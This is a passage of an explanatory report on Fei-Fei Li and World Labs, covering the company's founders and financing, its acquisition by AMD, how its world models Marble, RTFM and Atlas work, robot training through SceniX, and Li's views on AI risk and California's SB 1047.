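# Fei-Fei Li and the Leadership of World Labs

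## Who founded, financed and now owns World Labs

World Labs is a San Francisco company that develops AI models for generating and simulating three-dimensional environments. Fei-Fei Li, Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall founded it in 2024. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main challenger in AI chips, has owned it since November 2026. Li was World Labs' chief executive before the acquisition. She is now AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist and reports to Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). Johnson and Mildenhall lead the World Labs team with her.

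The company's stated goal is spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. It pursues this goal by building world models, which are AI models that represent how an environment looks and changes so that they can generate, reconstruct or simulate it. Oreskovic (2026) writes in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that the large language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google learn from text, whereas world models learn from data such as video, in the hope that they will learn to predict things like how a ball bounces.

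Another term, "frontier model", is central to disputes over AI law. It means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws often define it by the computing power used to train it. Li uses "frontier" more loosely in AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, where she describes her company's products as "frontier world models", though they specialise in 3D space and are not general-purpose.

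### Li's career before World Labs

Li moved from China to the United States as a teenager, studied physics at Princeton and earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 2005. She is best known for ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that she began around 2007 as a young professor at Princeton. Li thought computer vision needed more data, while most researchers in the field were working on better algorithms. Her group collected pictures from the web and paid tens of thousands of people, through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check what each one showed. ImageNet had 3.2 million images when the first paper on it appeared in 2009, and it later passed 14 million.

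From 2010, Li's group and its collaborators ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The 2012 winner was a neural network from the University of Toronto. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. That result led much of the field to take up deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

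Li joined Stanford in 2009 and directed the Stanford AI Lab from 2013 to 2018. Professors in such a lab run their own groups and raise much of their own money, so the director mostly coordinates their work rather than directing it. Li had something closer to corporate authority at Google Cloud, Google's computing rental business, where she was a vice president and chief scientist for AI and machine learning from January 2017 until late 2018. She was in charge of turning research into products for paying customers. One of these, Cloud AutoML, let a business train an image classifier on its own pictures without designing the model itself. The Google job was her only senior post inside a large listed company before AMD.

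In 2017 Li co-founded AI4ALL, a non-profit that grew out of a Stanford summer programme for girls and teaches AI to students from groups underrepresented in the field. In 2019 she and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost, opened the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) as co-directors. HAI funds research across the university and briefs legislators, and it gave Li a standing among policymakers that few company founders have.

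Li went on partial leave from Stanford to start World Labs and kept her HAI title while she ran the company. It is unclear whether she has kept her professorship and her role at HAI since joining AMD. Neither World Labs' notice of the sale nor the reports of its completion mention Stanford.

### What the other founders had built

Mildenhall is best known for neural radiance fields, or NeRF, which he and colleagues at Berkeley, Google and San Diego published in 2020. The method starts from a few dozen photographs of a scene taken from known positions. A small neural network takes as its input a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density, meaning how much that point blocks light. To draw one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at many points along it and adds up the colours:

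C = Σ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ

Here cᵢ and σᵢ are the colour and density at the i-th point, δᵢ is the distance to the next point, and Tᵢ is the share of light that passes through everything in front of it. The program compares the result with the real photograph, adjusts the network to reduce the error, and repeats. After enough rounds, the network can draw the scene from positions where no photograph was taken.

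NeRF had two limits that matter for a company like World Labs. It was slow, taking around half a minute per image because each pixel needed a couple of hundred queries. It also reconstructed only what the photographs showed, so it couldn't create a new world from a one-sentence description.

Lassner had worked on the speed problem at Facebook's Reality Labs, where he and Michael Zollhöfer built Pulsar, published in 2021. Pulsar represents a scene as many small coloured spheres and projects them directly onto the image. This takes far less computation than querying a neural network along every ray, and a learning program can still adjust each sphere to match a photograph. Pulsar is a forerunner of Gaussian splats, the small semi-transparent blobs that World Labs' products use to store scenes.

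Johnson worked on generating images. He earned his doctorate under Li at Stanford, where he also taught its well-known course on neural networks for vision with her. He then worked at Facebook's AI laboratory and became a professor at the University of Michigan. In 2016 he, Alexandre Alahi and Li published a method for repainting a photograph in the style of a given painting with a single pass through a network. It was about a thousand times faster than the earlier method, which optimised every picture from scratch. Two years later he helped write a system that drew images from a structured description of objects and their relations.

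Mildenhall had already tried to combine image generation with 3D. DreamFusion, which he and colleagues at Google and Berkeley published in 2022, starts with a random NeRF, renders it from a random angle, and uses an image generator to work out how the picture should change to fit a written prompt. It then adjusts the NeRF and repeats the process from another angle. Each run took more than an hour and produced a single object. Making whole scenes quickly required better generators, faster rendering and a great deal of training data, and the four founders had spent their careers on roughly these problems.

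### The money

World Labs launched publicly in September 2024 with $230 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and Radical Ventures. (Andreessen Horowitz was campaigning that year against SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Li also opposed.) World Labs did not give a valuation, but the Financial Times had reported in July 2024 that investors valued the company, then only a few months old, at more than $1 billion.

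World Labs made its second funding announcement in February 2026, three months after releasing Marble, its first commercial product. It had raised $1 billion, including $200 million from Autodesk, which makes design software for architects, engineers and film studios. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on the round, lists AMD, Autodesk, Emerson Collective, Fidelity, Nvidia and the Singaporean internet company Sea among the investors. World Labs again disclosed no valuation. Bloomberg had reported in January that the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $5 billion, but the final terms may have differed.

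| Made public | Amount | Investors | Disclosed valuation | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $230 million | Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and Radical Ventures led | None | More than $1 billion, by the Financial Times in July 2024 |
| February 2026 | $1 billion | No lead named; Autodesk gave $200 million, with AMD, Nvidia, Fidelity, Emerson Collective, Sea and others | None | About $5 billion, by Bloomberg in January 2026 |

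The two announcements add up to $1.23 billion, somewhat more than the "roughly $1 billion" in Oreskovic's account. AMD's price of about $8.2 billion is 6.7 times that total, but this ratio doesn't measure any investor's return, which depends on the price paid per share. If the February round closed at a valuation near $5 billion, its investors made about 60% on paper in seven months, and the 2024 investors did far better. The founders and staff also held shares, and there is no public record of how the proceeds were split between them and the investors.

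### The sale to AMD

AMD was a shareholder in World Labs and a supplier to it before becoming its buyer. Oreskovic reports that Li has called Su an early investor in World Labs, but he does not specify whether the money was Su's own or AMD's. In 2025 the two companies began what World Labs (2026), in its notice of the sale, calls "a deep technical partnership". Engineers from both companies worked on running World Labs' models efficiently on AMD's graphics processors (GPUs), both in training and in inference, the everyday use of a finished model. This work is laborious because most AI software was developed on Nvidia's chips, and a model that runs well on one maker's hardware can use another's inefficiently until engineers rewrite its most demanding parts.

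Li and Su appeared on stage together at the CES trade show in January 2026, and AMD invested more money in World Labs in February. In March, AMD's venture arm described a partnership that also included working with the cloud companies that rent out AMD's chips to help with sales.

AMD and World Labs announced the purchase on 28 September 2026. The all-stock deal needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to close it by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026). In an all-stock deal, the seller's shareholders receive shares in the buyer instead of cash, so the value of what they receive depends on the buyer's share price. Lilly (2026), in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*, ranks the purchase as AMD's second-largest acquisition. AMD's shares barely moved in after-hours trading on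 the day of the announcement.

The approvals came quickly. AMD gave notice on 16 November that the acquisition was complete, but Kwon (2026) reports in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략* that AMD's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives the closing date as 13 November. The filing lists the payment as 14,978,322 AMD shares. Dividing the announced price of $8.2 billion by that number gives about $547 a share, but the true figure may differ because the price could include AMD's earlier stake or stock awards that World Labs' employees have yet to receive.

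Nvidia, AMD's chief rival, and its venture arm had both invested in World Labs. They received a combined 437,338 AMD shares in exchange for their stakes, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Extend Losses After Resale Filing* (2026). That is 2.9% of what AMD paid, or about $240 million at the rough price above. Nvidia therefore lost its holding in World Labs and became a very small shareholder in AMD. In late November AMD registered the shares it had issued for World Labs for resale, which allows their holders to sell them on the open market. The filing does not disclose whether Nvidia plans to sell.

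Evertiq's *AMD to acquire World Labs in $8.2 billion all-stock deal* (2026) describes AMD's stated aim as designing hardware, software and systems around the needs of emerging models. At the closing, Su said AMD's task "requires us to optimize compute platforms and models together". A chip takes years to get from first design to customers, so its designers have to guess what calculations models will need by then. Researchers who are building the next models can improve that guess and warn designers early about problems such as too little memory or data moving too slowly for simulation.

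World Labs gave its reasons as "scaling our efforts, scaling our reach, and getting closer to the hardware". Li wrote on the day of the announcement that without a hardware effort of its own, AI "is hobbled in efficiency" and, for her company's purposes, "remains trapped in the digital world".

These reasons, which the companies gave when they announced the deal, explain a partnership better than a sale. The two were already tuning models for AMD's chips and could have carried on as supplier and customer. Ownership gives AMD a claim on the team's knowledge that it no longer shares with Nvidia, which was also an investor until November. It gives World Labs a wealthy parent with its own supply of processors. World Labs had raised a large sum for a start-up, but a modest one compared with its competitors. Nvidia builds its own world models, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,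 launched another well-funded rival, AMI Labs, in March 2026. Neither World Labs nor AMD has cited the cost of training as a motive, but "scaling our efforts" is hard to read any other way.

The notice also commits both companies to "widely accessible open models", meaning models that outsiders can use and build on. AMD has a commercial interest in this because it makes its money from chips and benefits when good models that run well on them are cheap or free. World Labs charged for its product, Marble. The notice does not cover what will happen to Marble's paying customers, or whether Atlas, the newer model World Labs introduced that month, will be one of the open models.

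### Who decides now

An independent start-up answers to a board of directors elected by its shareholders. As a private company, World Labs did not have to disclose how its founders and investors divided votes and board seats. Investors who put in hundreds of millions of dollars usually get a board seat and a veto over some large decisions, such as a sale. Within those limits, the founders set the research agenda and the budget. The need to persuade investors every year or two that the company deserved more money kept the founders in check.

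AMD now owns all of World Labs and funds it from its own budget. Su decides how much the unit gets, subject to AMD's board. She can close a project, move the researchers to other work or replace Li. Li could in principle take a disagreement to the board, but Su chairs it. The founders also have no significant influence as shareholders. AMD had about 1.66 billion shares outstanding in mid-November, so everyone who sold it World Labs shares, including investors, received a combined stake of about 0.9% in AMD.

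The unit also has to compete for resources inside AMD, whose largest commitments are elsewhere. OpenAI and Meta each hold a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent apiece. The warrants take effect in stages as the two companies buy AMD's processors, and the full amount depends on purchases equivalent to six gigawatts of computing, EconoTimes reports. Each warrant covers more than ten times as many shares as AMD paid for World Labs. AMD cannot sell these customers the processors that Li's team uses for training, so Su has to choose between the two uses when chips are scarce.

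World Labs promises in its notice that Johnson and Mildenhall will "continue leading" the team. The notice does not mention Lassner. It also does not guarantee a budget or independence in research, though the contract may. According to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026), the researchers will continue their foundational model work and also collaborate with AMD's engineers. These duties will sometimes conflict, since a study of how a future chip handles simulation may be very valuable to AMD but do little for spatial intelligence.

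Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 suggests how such an arrangement can develop. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had refused. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI groups and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge of the combined organisation, with far more people and computing power than before. Hassabis never got the formal autonomy, but his influence grew because Google came to depend on what his group made.

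Li's position rests on the same kind of dependence. Most of what AMD bought is a team of researchers, and California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. If Su overruled Li on something that mattered to the team, its members could leave, and AMD would be left with the code and the existing models. Li therefore has bargaining power as long as the researchers would follow her and AMD wants what they make. This protects her less than controlling her own company would, because AMD can decide at any time that it wants something else.

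The sale also changes Li's position in debates over AI regulation. When she argued over California's AI bills in 2024 and 2025, she was a professor and the head of a start-up. She is now an officer of a listed company that sells processors to OpenAI and Meta, two of the developers that frontier-model laws are meant to regulate.

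## What spatial intelligence means and how the products work

World Labs bases its products on the argument that language is not enough for intelligence, that acting in the world requires a model of space, and that this model must be generative, multimodal and interactive. Li makes this argument most fully in *From Words to Worlds*, an essay she published on 10 November 2025, two days before Marble's general release. She calls large language models "wordsmiths in the dark", fluent about a world they have no experience of.

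### Li's argument

Li draws part of her evidence for the first premise from evolution. Animals sensed and moved long before any of them spoke, and many scientists suspect that this loop of perceiving and acting drove the growth of nervous systems. She also cites two episodes from the history of science. Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA by moving metal plates and wire around until the pieces fitted, and Eratosthenes worked out the Earth's circumference from a shadow. She claims that text alone can capture none of this. That is plausible for the plates and wire but doubtful for the shadow, because Eratosthenes's reasoning is spatial but can be stated in a sentence. He found that the sun stood 7 degrees off vertical in Alexandria when it was directly overhead in Syene. Seven degrees is about a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is about fifty times the distance between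 the two cities.

Her better evidence is how AI models performed in late 2025. By her account, the best multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. They couldn't navigate mazes or predict basic physics, and AI-generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds.

Failures in 2025 don't show that the approach has reached its limit, though. Language models learned to translate and write programs from more data and computing, without components designed for either skill. Models could acquire spatial skill the same way, especially from video, which records objects moving through space. Some of the evidence for this comes from World Labs. Its RTFM model, which generates video as a user moves through a scene, learned to draw reflections and shadows just from seeing them in training. In *RTFM* (2025), the post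 that introduced the model, World Labs also says it believes in "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's argument that simple methods that use ever more computing tend to outperform others.

Li's reply concerns how models represent images and video. Current systems cut them into tokens, small chunks of data, and arrange these in one- or two-dimensional sequences. She argues that this makes simple spatial tasks "unnecessarily difficult", such as counting the different chairs in a short video. A chair that appears in forty frames produces forty groups of tokens, and nothing in their order marks them as one chair. If the model also records where in the room each group belongs, all forty have the same location. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, the paper that introduced the video-model benchmark WRBench, gives her some support on memory.

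A model with enough computing power might still manage a task that is "unnecessarily difficult", however. Li and the believers in scale therefore disagree less than her rhetoric suggests. Both want large models and a lot of video, but they differ over how much knowledge of three-dimensional space the designers should build in. World Labs' own products have varied in how much they build in.

The second premise is easier to accept. A driver parking a car has to picture the gap between bumper and kerb before the car is in it, and a robot reaching for a mug has to predict where its hand will end up. But if Li means the AI of 2025, she overstates the point when she writes that AI without spatial intelligence "cannot effectively drive our cars", because driverless cars were already carrying passengers. According to World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), some of the most successful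 driverless cars run on models that learned partly in simulation, which fits her premise well enough.

The third premise is that a world model must be generative, multimodal and interactive. A generative model can produce varied worlds whose appearance, geometry and physics stay consistent, and whose present follows from their past. A multimodal model accepts whatever partial information is available, including images, depth measurements, text, gestures and actions. An interactive model outputs the next state of the world when given an action. Neither of the company's models at the time fully met the last condition. RTFM responded to a moving camera but did not yet model worlds in which things happen, and Li called Marble "only our first step". A month later, Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After ChatGPT?*, discussed physics as what world models lacked.

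### Renderers, simulators and planners

By mid-2026 so many different systems were called "world models" that World Labs tried to sort them in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The paper starts from a loop used for decades in textbooks on reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from the results of their actions. At each moment t the world is in some state sₜ, a complete description of every object, position and speed. The agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, receives only an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and never sees the state itself. It then chooses an action aₜ, which moves the world to a new state sₜ₊₁.

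A renderer outputs observations, a simulator outputs states and a planner outputs actions. For a cup on a table, a renderer draws the cup from a new angle, a simulator computes where it goes when somebody pushes it, and a planner works out how a hand should pick it up.

World Labs considers the simulator the most important of these, because an accurate state can be used to produce both the picture and the consequences of an action, while a good picture isn't enough to recover the state behind it. The company gives the example of an AI-generated drone shot of a city, where the buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through the streets. Simulators are also the hardest to train, because 3D data that records shapes, materials and physical properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than online video.

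World Labs defines a simulator loosely, in a way that matters for its own products. It first asks for a "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful" representation, but shortly afterwards it asks for sound geometry, Newtonian physics and realistic dynamics together. A motionless 3D room could meet the first definition but not the second.

World Labs itself classed RTFM as a renderer and Marble as a first step into simulation. The other placements in this table apply the company's definitions to later work.

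| Product | Introduced | Output | Place in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM | October 2025 | Video frames | Renderer |
| Marble | November 2025 | 3D scenes and video | Renderer, with the geometry of a simulator |
| SceniX's robot engine | July 2026 | Interactive copies of robot tasks | Simulator, used to train planners |
| Atlas | September 2026 | Images, video and 3D scenes | Renderer and geometric simulator |
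| Frameboy | November 2026 | Frames from Atlas in real time | Renderer |

### Marble and the stored scene

World Labs showed its first navigable 3D worlds, which ran in a web browser, in December 2024, according to the list of posts in its *Research & Insights*. Contrary Research's *World Labs* still calls such systems "Large World Models", World Labs' early name for them. World Labs turned the idea into a product called Marble.

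When a user uploads one photograph of a living room, Marble has to estimate how far away each visible surface is and invent the rest of the room, including the wall behind the camera. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) acknowledges that this gives the user limited control. Users who want more control can supply several pictures, such as one of the front of the room and one of the back, and Marble generates the space between them. It also accepts text and video, and it lets users edit a finished world, expand it or join it to another.

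Chisel, the layout tool, lets the user control the shape of the space. The user first blocks out a room with plain walls and boxes, a rough model that game designers call a graybox, and then describes how the room should look. The same boxes can become a castle hall or a space station, because the description changes how things look but not where they are.

The user can export the result as Gaussian splats, a mesh or a video. Each splat is a soft-edged blob with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, the program finds the splats that overlap it, sorts them from near to far and blends them with the same sum that Mildenhall's NeRF used. But the colours and opacities are already in the file, so no neural network has to run while someone looks around. An ordinary graphics chip can redraw the scene many times a second.

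Splats have no solid surface, so a ball dropped into a scene made only of splats would fall through the floor. A mesh describes surfaces as connected triangles, the format most game and physics engines use. Marble can produce a simplified collision mesh alongside the splats so that these engines can detect the floor and walls. Video is the least flexible export because it fixes the camera's path. In January 2026, World Labs added the World API, which lets other companies' software request worlds from Marble directly.

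### RTFM and the generated frame

RTFM makes frames without storing a 3D scene. Like Atlas, it is an autoregressive diffusion transformer. A transformer is a neural network in which each piece of the input can use information from every other piece. Diffusion means the network makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Autoregressive means it makes frames in sequence, each based on existing frames.

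The difficulty is memory. A user who walks down a corridor and comes back expects to find the same room. A plain video model can ensure this only by checking all its earlier frames, which keep accumulating. An hour of video at 60 frames a second contains 216,000 frames, so comparing each new frame with all the previous ones would take about 23 billion comparisons.

World Labs' solution is to give every frame a pose, meaning the position and direction of the camera in 3D space. When the user moves, RTFM takes the new pose, retrieves stored frames from nearby and generates the next frame from those alone. World Labs calls this "context juggling". If the model retrieved, say, ten frames each time, the hour would need about two million comparisons, and the computation for each frame would stay the same however long the user wandered. The poses build in the knowledge that the world has three dimensions,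 but RTFM has to learn everything else about shape and light from video.

Even so, the method needs a lot of computing power. World Labs estimates that a straightforward video model would have to produce more than 100,000 tokens a second, roughly the length of *Frankenstein*, to generate interactive 4K video at 60 frames a second. Keeping an hour of that video consistent would mean processing a context of well over 100 million tokens. The company said this was neither feasible nor economic on the hardware of 2025, so it designed RTFM to run on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, with less detailed output.

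Marble's design is safer for persistence because a saved scene is a file that stays the same. RTFM's world lasts only as long as the model retrieves the right frames and redraws them faithfully, which World Labs says it can do without limit. Marble's advantage is even larger for editing. A designer can delete a splat or move a wall in a mesh, whereas an RTFM user would have to change every stored frame that shows a wall to move it.

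The comparison is less one-sided on physics. Marble's collision mesh stops a ball at the floor, but it doesn't include the weight of a chair or the friction of a carpet, both of which a physics engine needs to work out what happens when someone pushes the chair. RTFM has no geometry for an engine to use. It may still have more room to improve, because a network that learned reflections from video might also learn how chairs slide.

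### Atlas

Atlas, which World Labs introduced on 1 September 2026, combines the two designs by generating frames as RTFM does and also outputting explicit 3D scenes. Rubloff, in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*, contrasts its Gaussian splats with RTFM, which had no explicit geometry. World Labs pretrained Atlas from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data rather than adapting an existing video model. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model can generate up to a minute of 1440p video along a camera path that the user draws.

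Like a language model, Atlas first encodes its input into a context and then generates output to match. But each image in Atlas's context has a position in 3D space. A user can place pictures of two unrelated rooms a few metres apart, and Atlas will generate a doorway or a hall to connect them.

Atlas reconstructs more of a scene and invents less as it receives more photographs. In World Labs' example, it receives one ground-level photograph of a garden and generates an aerial view of the whole property. The garden is accurate, but everything around it is invented. Adding a photograph of the cottage next to the garden makes the cottage accurate too, but Atlas still invents the main house. A third photograph, of the house, makes the whole scene accurate. The company says two or three images are typically enough for a faithful result, and Atlas can use more than a hundred.

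Someone who saw only the first aerial view would have little reason to doubt that the house was real. This becomes a practical problem when people take measurements from the output. According to 虎嗅网's *李飞飞World Labs发布Atlas* (2026), Atlas can give the distance to every pixel and the 3D coordinates of millions of points, so a user can read off the diameter of a cup or the gap between a table and a wall. The invented house also has dimensions, as precise as the garden's, but they don't correspond to anything real.

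World Labs tested Atlas on camera control and reconstruction. SiliconANGLE reports that people overwhelmingly preferred Atlas to rivals such as Gemini Omni Flash and FLUX in a blind comparison of how well models followed a camera path. The task may have favoured Atlas, which takes exact camera geometry as an input, because a rival that has to follow a description in words starts at a disadvantage. The result suggests that Atlas puts the camera where the user wants it, which film-makers care about, but the comparison didn't measure whether the scene's geometry is correct.

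SiliconANGLE reports that Atlas beat several leading open-source models in tests of reconstructing 3D shape from a small number of images. World Labs also claims that Atlas outperforms the best specialised reconstruction models, which would be impressive for a general model if outside researchers can repeat the result.

Outsiders have limited material for studying Atlas. World Labs' research list has three posts on Atlas and no technical paper. The launch post names the type of architecture and says that performance improves with more training compute. The general release on 12 November came with tools and developer APIs, which let outsiders test what Atlas produces but not examine how World Labs trained it.

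A week before that release, World Labs put out Frameboy, a demonstration that streams up to 15 frames a second from a faster variant of Atlas. Atlas is much larger than RTFM and was trained on orders of magnitude more data. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) acknowledges that the demonstration needs a powerful cloud server and "is not cheap" compared with drawing a stored scene on the user's own machine. That cost helps explain why a chip-maker would be appealing as a parent company.

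Marble's position has been unclear since November. When World Labs launched Atlas, it planned to use Atlas to power future versions of Marble. By 16 November, the company was inviting visitors to its homepage to build with Atlas, listing Chisel among the Atlas tools and directing developers to an Atlas API. Marble still appeared in the community showcase and in a slogan at the foot of the page. World Labs has not announced that it is retiring Marble, but Atlas has replaced it as the main product.

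### Training robots

Robots are the hardest test of the argument, because a robot that acts on wrong geometry drops things. Training data for robots is also scarce. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* argues that no robotics company can afford to rely only on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. World Labs had already tried Marble for this purpose with Lightwheel, a simulation company. In a case study of that work, World Labs describes turning a small amount of real-world material into scenes for testing robots.

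In July 2026, World Labs bought SceniX, a robotics and simulation company. Yunzhu Li, a SceniX co-founder and an assistant professor at Columbia University, explained the purchase alongside Fei-Fei Li in the conversation *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026). In SceniX's method, called real-to-sim-to-real, engineers record a physical task, including the robot, its sensors, the objects and demonstrations of the work, and rebuild it as a simulation. To check the simulation, they run the same movements in it and in the real setup without letting the robot adjust to what it sees, so any difference in the outcome exposes an error in the simulation. They then vary the lighting, clutter, physics, camera angle and starting positions to turn one task into thousands. A policy, the program that chooses the robot's movements, trains on these variations before it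 controls a real robot.

虎嗅网 reports that robots trained this way packed boxes, wound cable and moved test tubes, and that the policies ran on real arms for an hour without a break. World Labs claims reliable operation "for hours". The company also advertises "zero real-world training data", which is true of the policy's training in a narrow sense. But the simulation is built from recordings of the real task, including demonstrations, so each new task still requires real-world recordings. The basic idea is not new. In 2018, OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn a block by training it entirely in simulation. World Labs claims to be the first to do this across different robots and tasks.

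The simulation can also be used to predict which policies will work. For this, World Labs doesn't need simulated success rates to match real ones. If three policies succeed 90%, 70% and 40% of the time in simulation and 60%, 45% and 20% in reality, the simulated rates are far too high but still show which policy is best. 虎嗅网 compares this to the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, where a model wing only had to show which shape was better.

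Video models can do this too, and here there is data to support the objection about scale. *WorldGym* describes a system that starts with a single frame from a real robot. The policy picks an action, a video model generates what the camera would see next, and this repeats until another model judges whether the robot succeeded. Success rates inside the video model correlated highly with real ones. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.986 for the company's own video model and 0.98 for PolaRiS, a simulator that reconstructs scenes in 3D. Both ranked the policies they shared in the correct order. The test involved few policies and only tabletop tasks, so the difference between the two correlations means little. Still, the video model matched the 3D simulator, which is evidence against the view that robots need an explicit 3D scene.

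World Labs' side disagrees, arguing that pure video models lack physical and spatial consistency and so cannot give a robot useful feedback, according to 钛媒体's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局*, a write-up of the conversation about SceniX. Runway's figures make this claim hard to defend for ranking policies on tabletop tasks. The claim is more convincing for training, where a policy may practise thousands of times and learn to exploit any error in the simulated physics, and for long tasks in which objects leave the camera's view and must still be there when it turns back. Li has kept making the case for world models in robotics, and spoke about them in November 2026 at CoRL, a leading conference on robot learning, as reported by 齐 (2026) in *李飞飞最新 CoRL2026 演讲实录*.

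## Li's views on AI risk and her case against SB 1047

Li uses "human-centered AI" to mean AI that people design and govern to augment human beings and respect their dignity and agency. She set out the idea in a New York Times essay in March 2018, a year before HAI opened. In it she asked researchers to draw on a fuller picture of human intelligence, build machines that enhance people instead of replacing them, and let concern for people guide the work. Nearly every AI company would agree with these goals, so the phrase is not very informative until Li applies it to particular risks and decisions.

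### The risks Li stresses

The risks Li talks about most are disinformation, lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of data and computing power in a few companies. She ranks human extinction below these. In October 2023 she discussed AI's dangers on stage in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had left Google that spring to warn that AI might escape human control. Li gave more weight to harms that society already faced, and a month later she told the Guardian that she was "more concerned about the risks that are here and now".

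That statement is about priorities and leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks extinction is improbable could still want rules to prevent it, because the loss would be total and the rules would have to exist beforehand. Li's view also assumes that governments can wait for better evidence and still act in time, and her real disagreement with Hinton is over that assumption.

She came closer to stating that premise in the Financial Times in February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. She proposed that AI policy should be based on science rather than science fiction, be pragmatic rather than ideological, and empower the whole AI ecosystem, including open-source developers and universities. The first principle is sensible as a warning against basing laws on fiction. Applied strictly, though, it would exclude any accident that has not happened yet, including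 the kinds that reactor engineers routinely plan for.

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, was an early test of her ideas. Google won a contract to work on it in 2017, while Li was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud. When colleagues asked her that September how the company should present the contract, she replied, "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI." She warned that the press would seize on weaponised AI to damage Google, and she wanted to protect the company's image as a champion of "humanistic AI". The New York Times published the emails in May 2018.

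Li's colleagues had asked about publicity, so it isn't surprising that her answer was about publicity. But in the published emails she treats human-centered AI as a reputation to guard, and does not use it to ask whether Google should do the work. After the emails came out, Li said it was "deeply against my principles" to work on a project she thought would weaponise AI. Neither that statement nor the term "human-centered" settles whether software that picks out vehicles in drone footage counts as weaponising AI, since it does not fire weapons but can help an officer choose a target. In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested, Google decided to let the contract lapse.

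### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent what the bill called critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The bill also covered harm on that scale from an AI model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act would be a crime when committed by a person.

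The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed at the end of August, applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted in July that no publicly disclosed model had yet passed the computing threshold.

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, have the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to run those tests and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill also required an annual independent audit and a report to the state's attorney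 general within 72 hours of a safety incident.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for later violations, in addition to damages.

Li's article appeared on 6 August, when the bill's 3 July version was current. Wiener announced substantial changes on 15 August, and legislators amended the text on 19 and 22 August, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The earlier provisions below come from Orrick's summary and the draft in *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing.

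| Provision | June and July 2024 | As passed in late August |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that makes someone a developer | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, if it also costs more than $10 million |
| Standard for preventing critical harm | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
| Main regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
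| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives it controls | Training, and only models and derivatives it controls |

#### A university team and an open-weight model

Suppose a company spends about $400 million and 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a model with 400 billion parameters, then publishes the weights so that anyone can download and modify it. A university team fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains it further, on a billion tokens of medical text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

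6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

A data-centre chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 1,700 hours for this, which would cost about $5,000 at $3 an hour. The threshold for becoming a developer was 12,500 times this amount of computing, so neither version of the bill would have required a protocol, audit or shutdown plan from the team.

The company would have remained responsible for its original model. The earlier text also treated the team's version as a "covered model derivative" and required the company to take reasonable safeguards against critical harm from it. Oddly, the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading the team's version was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The company would still have had to assess beforehand what such modifications could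 do to its model.

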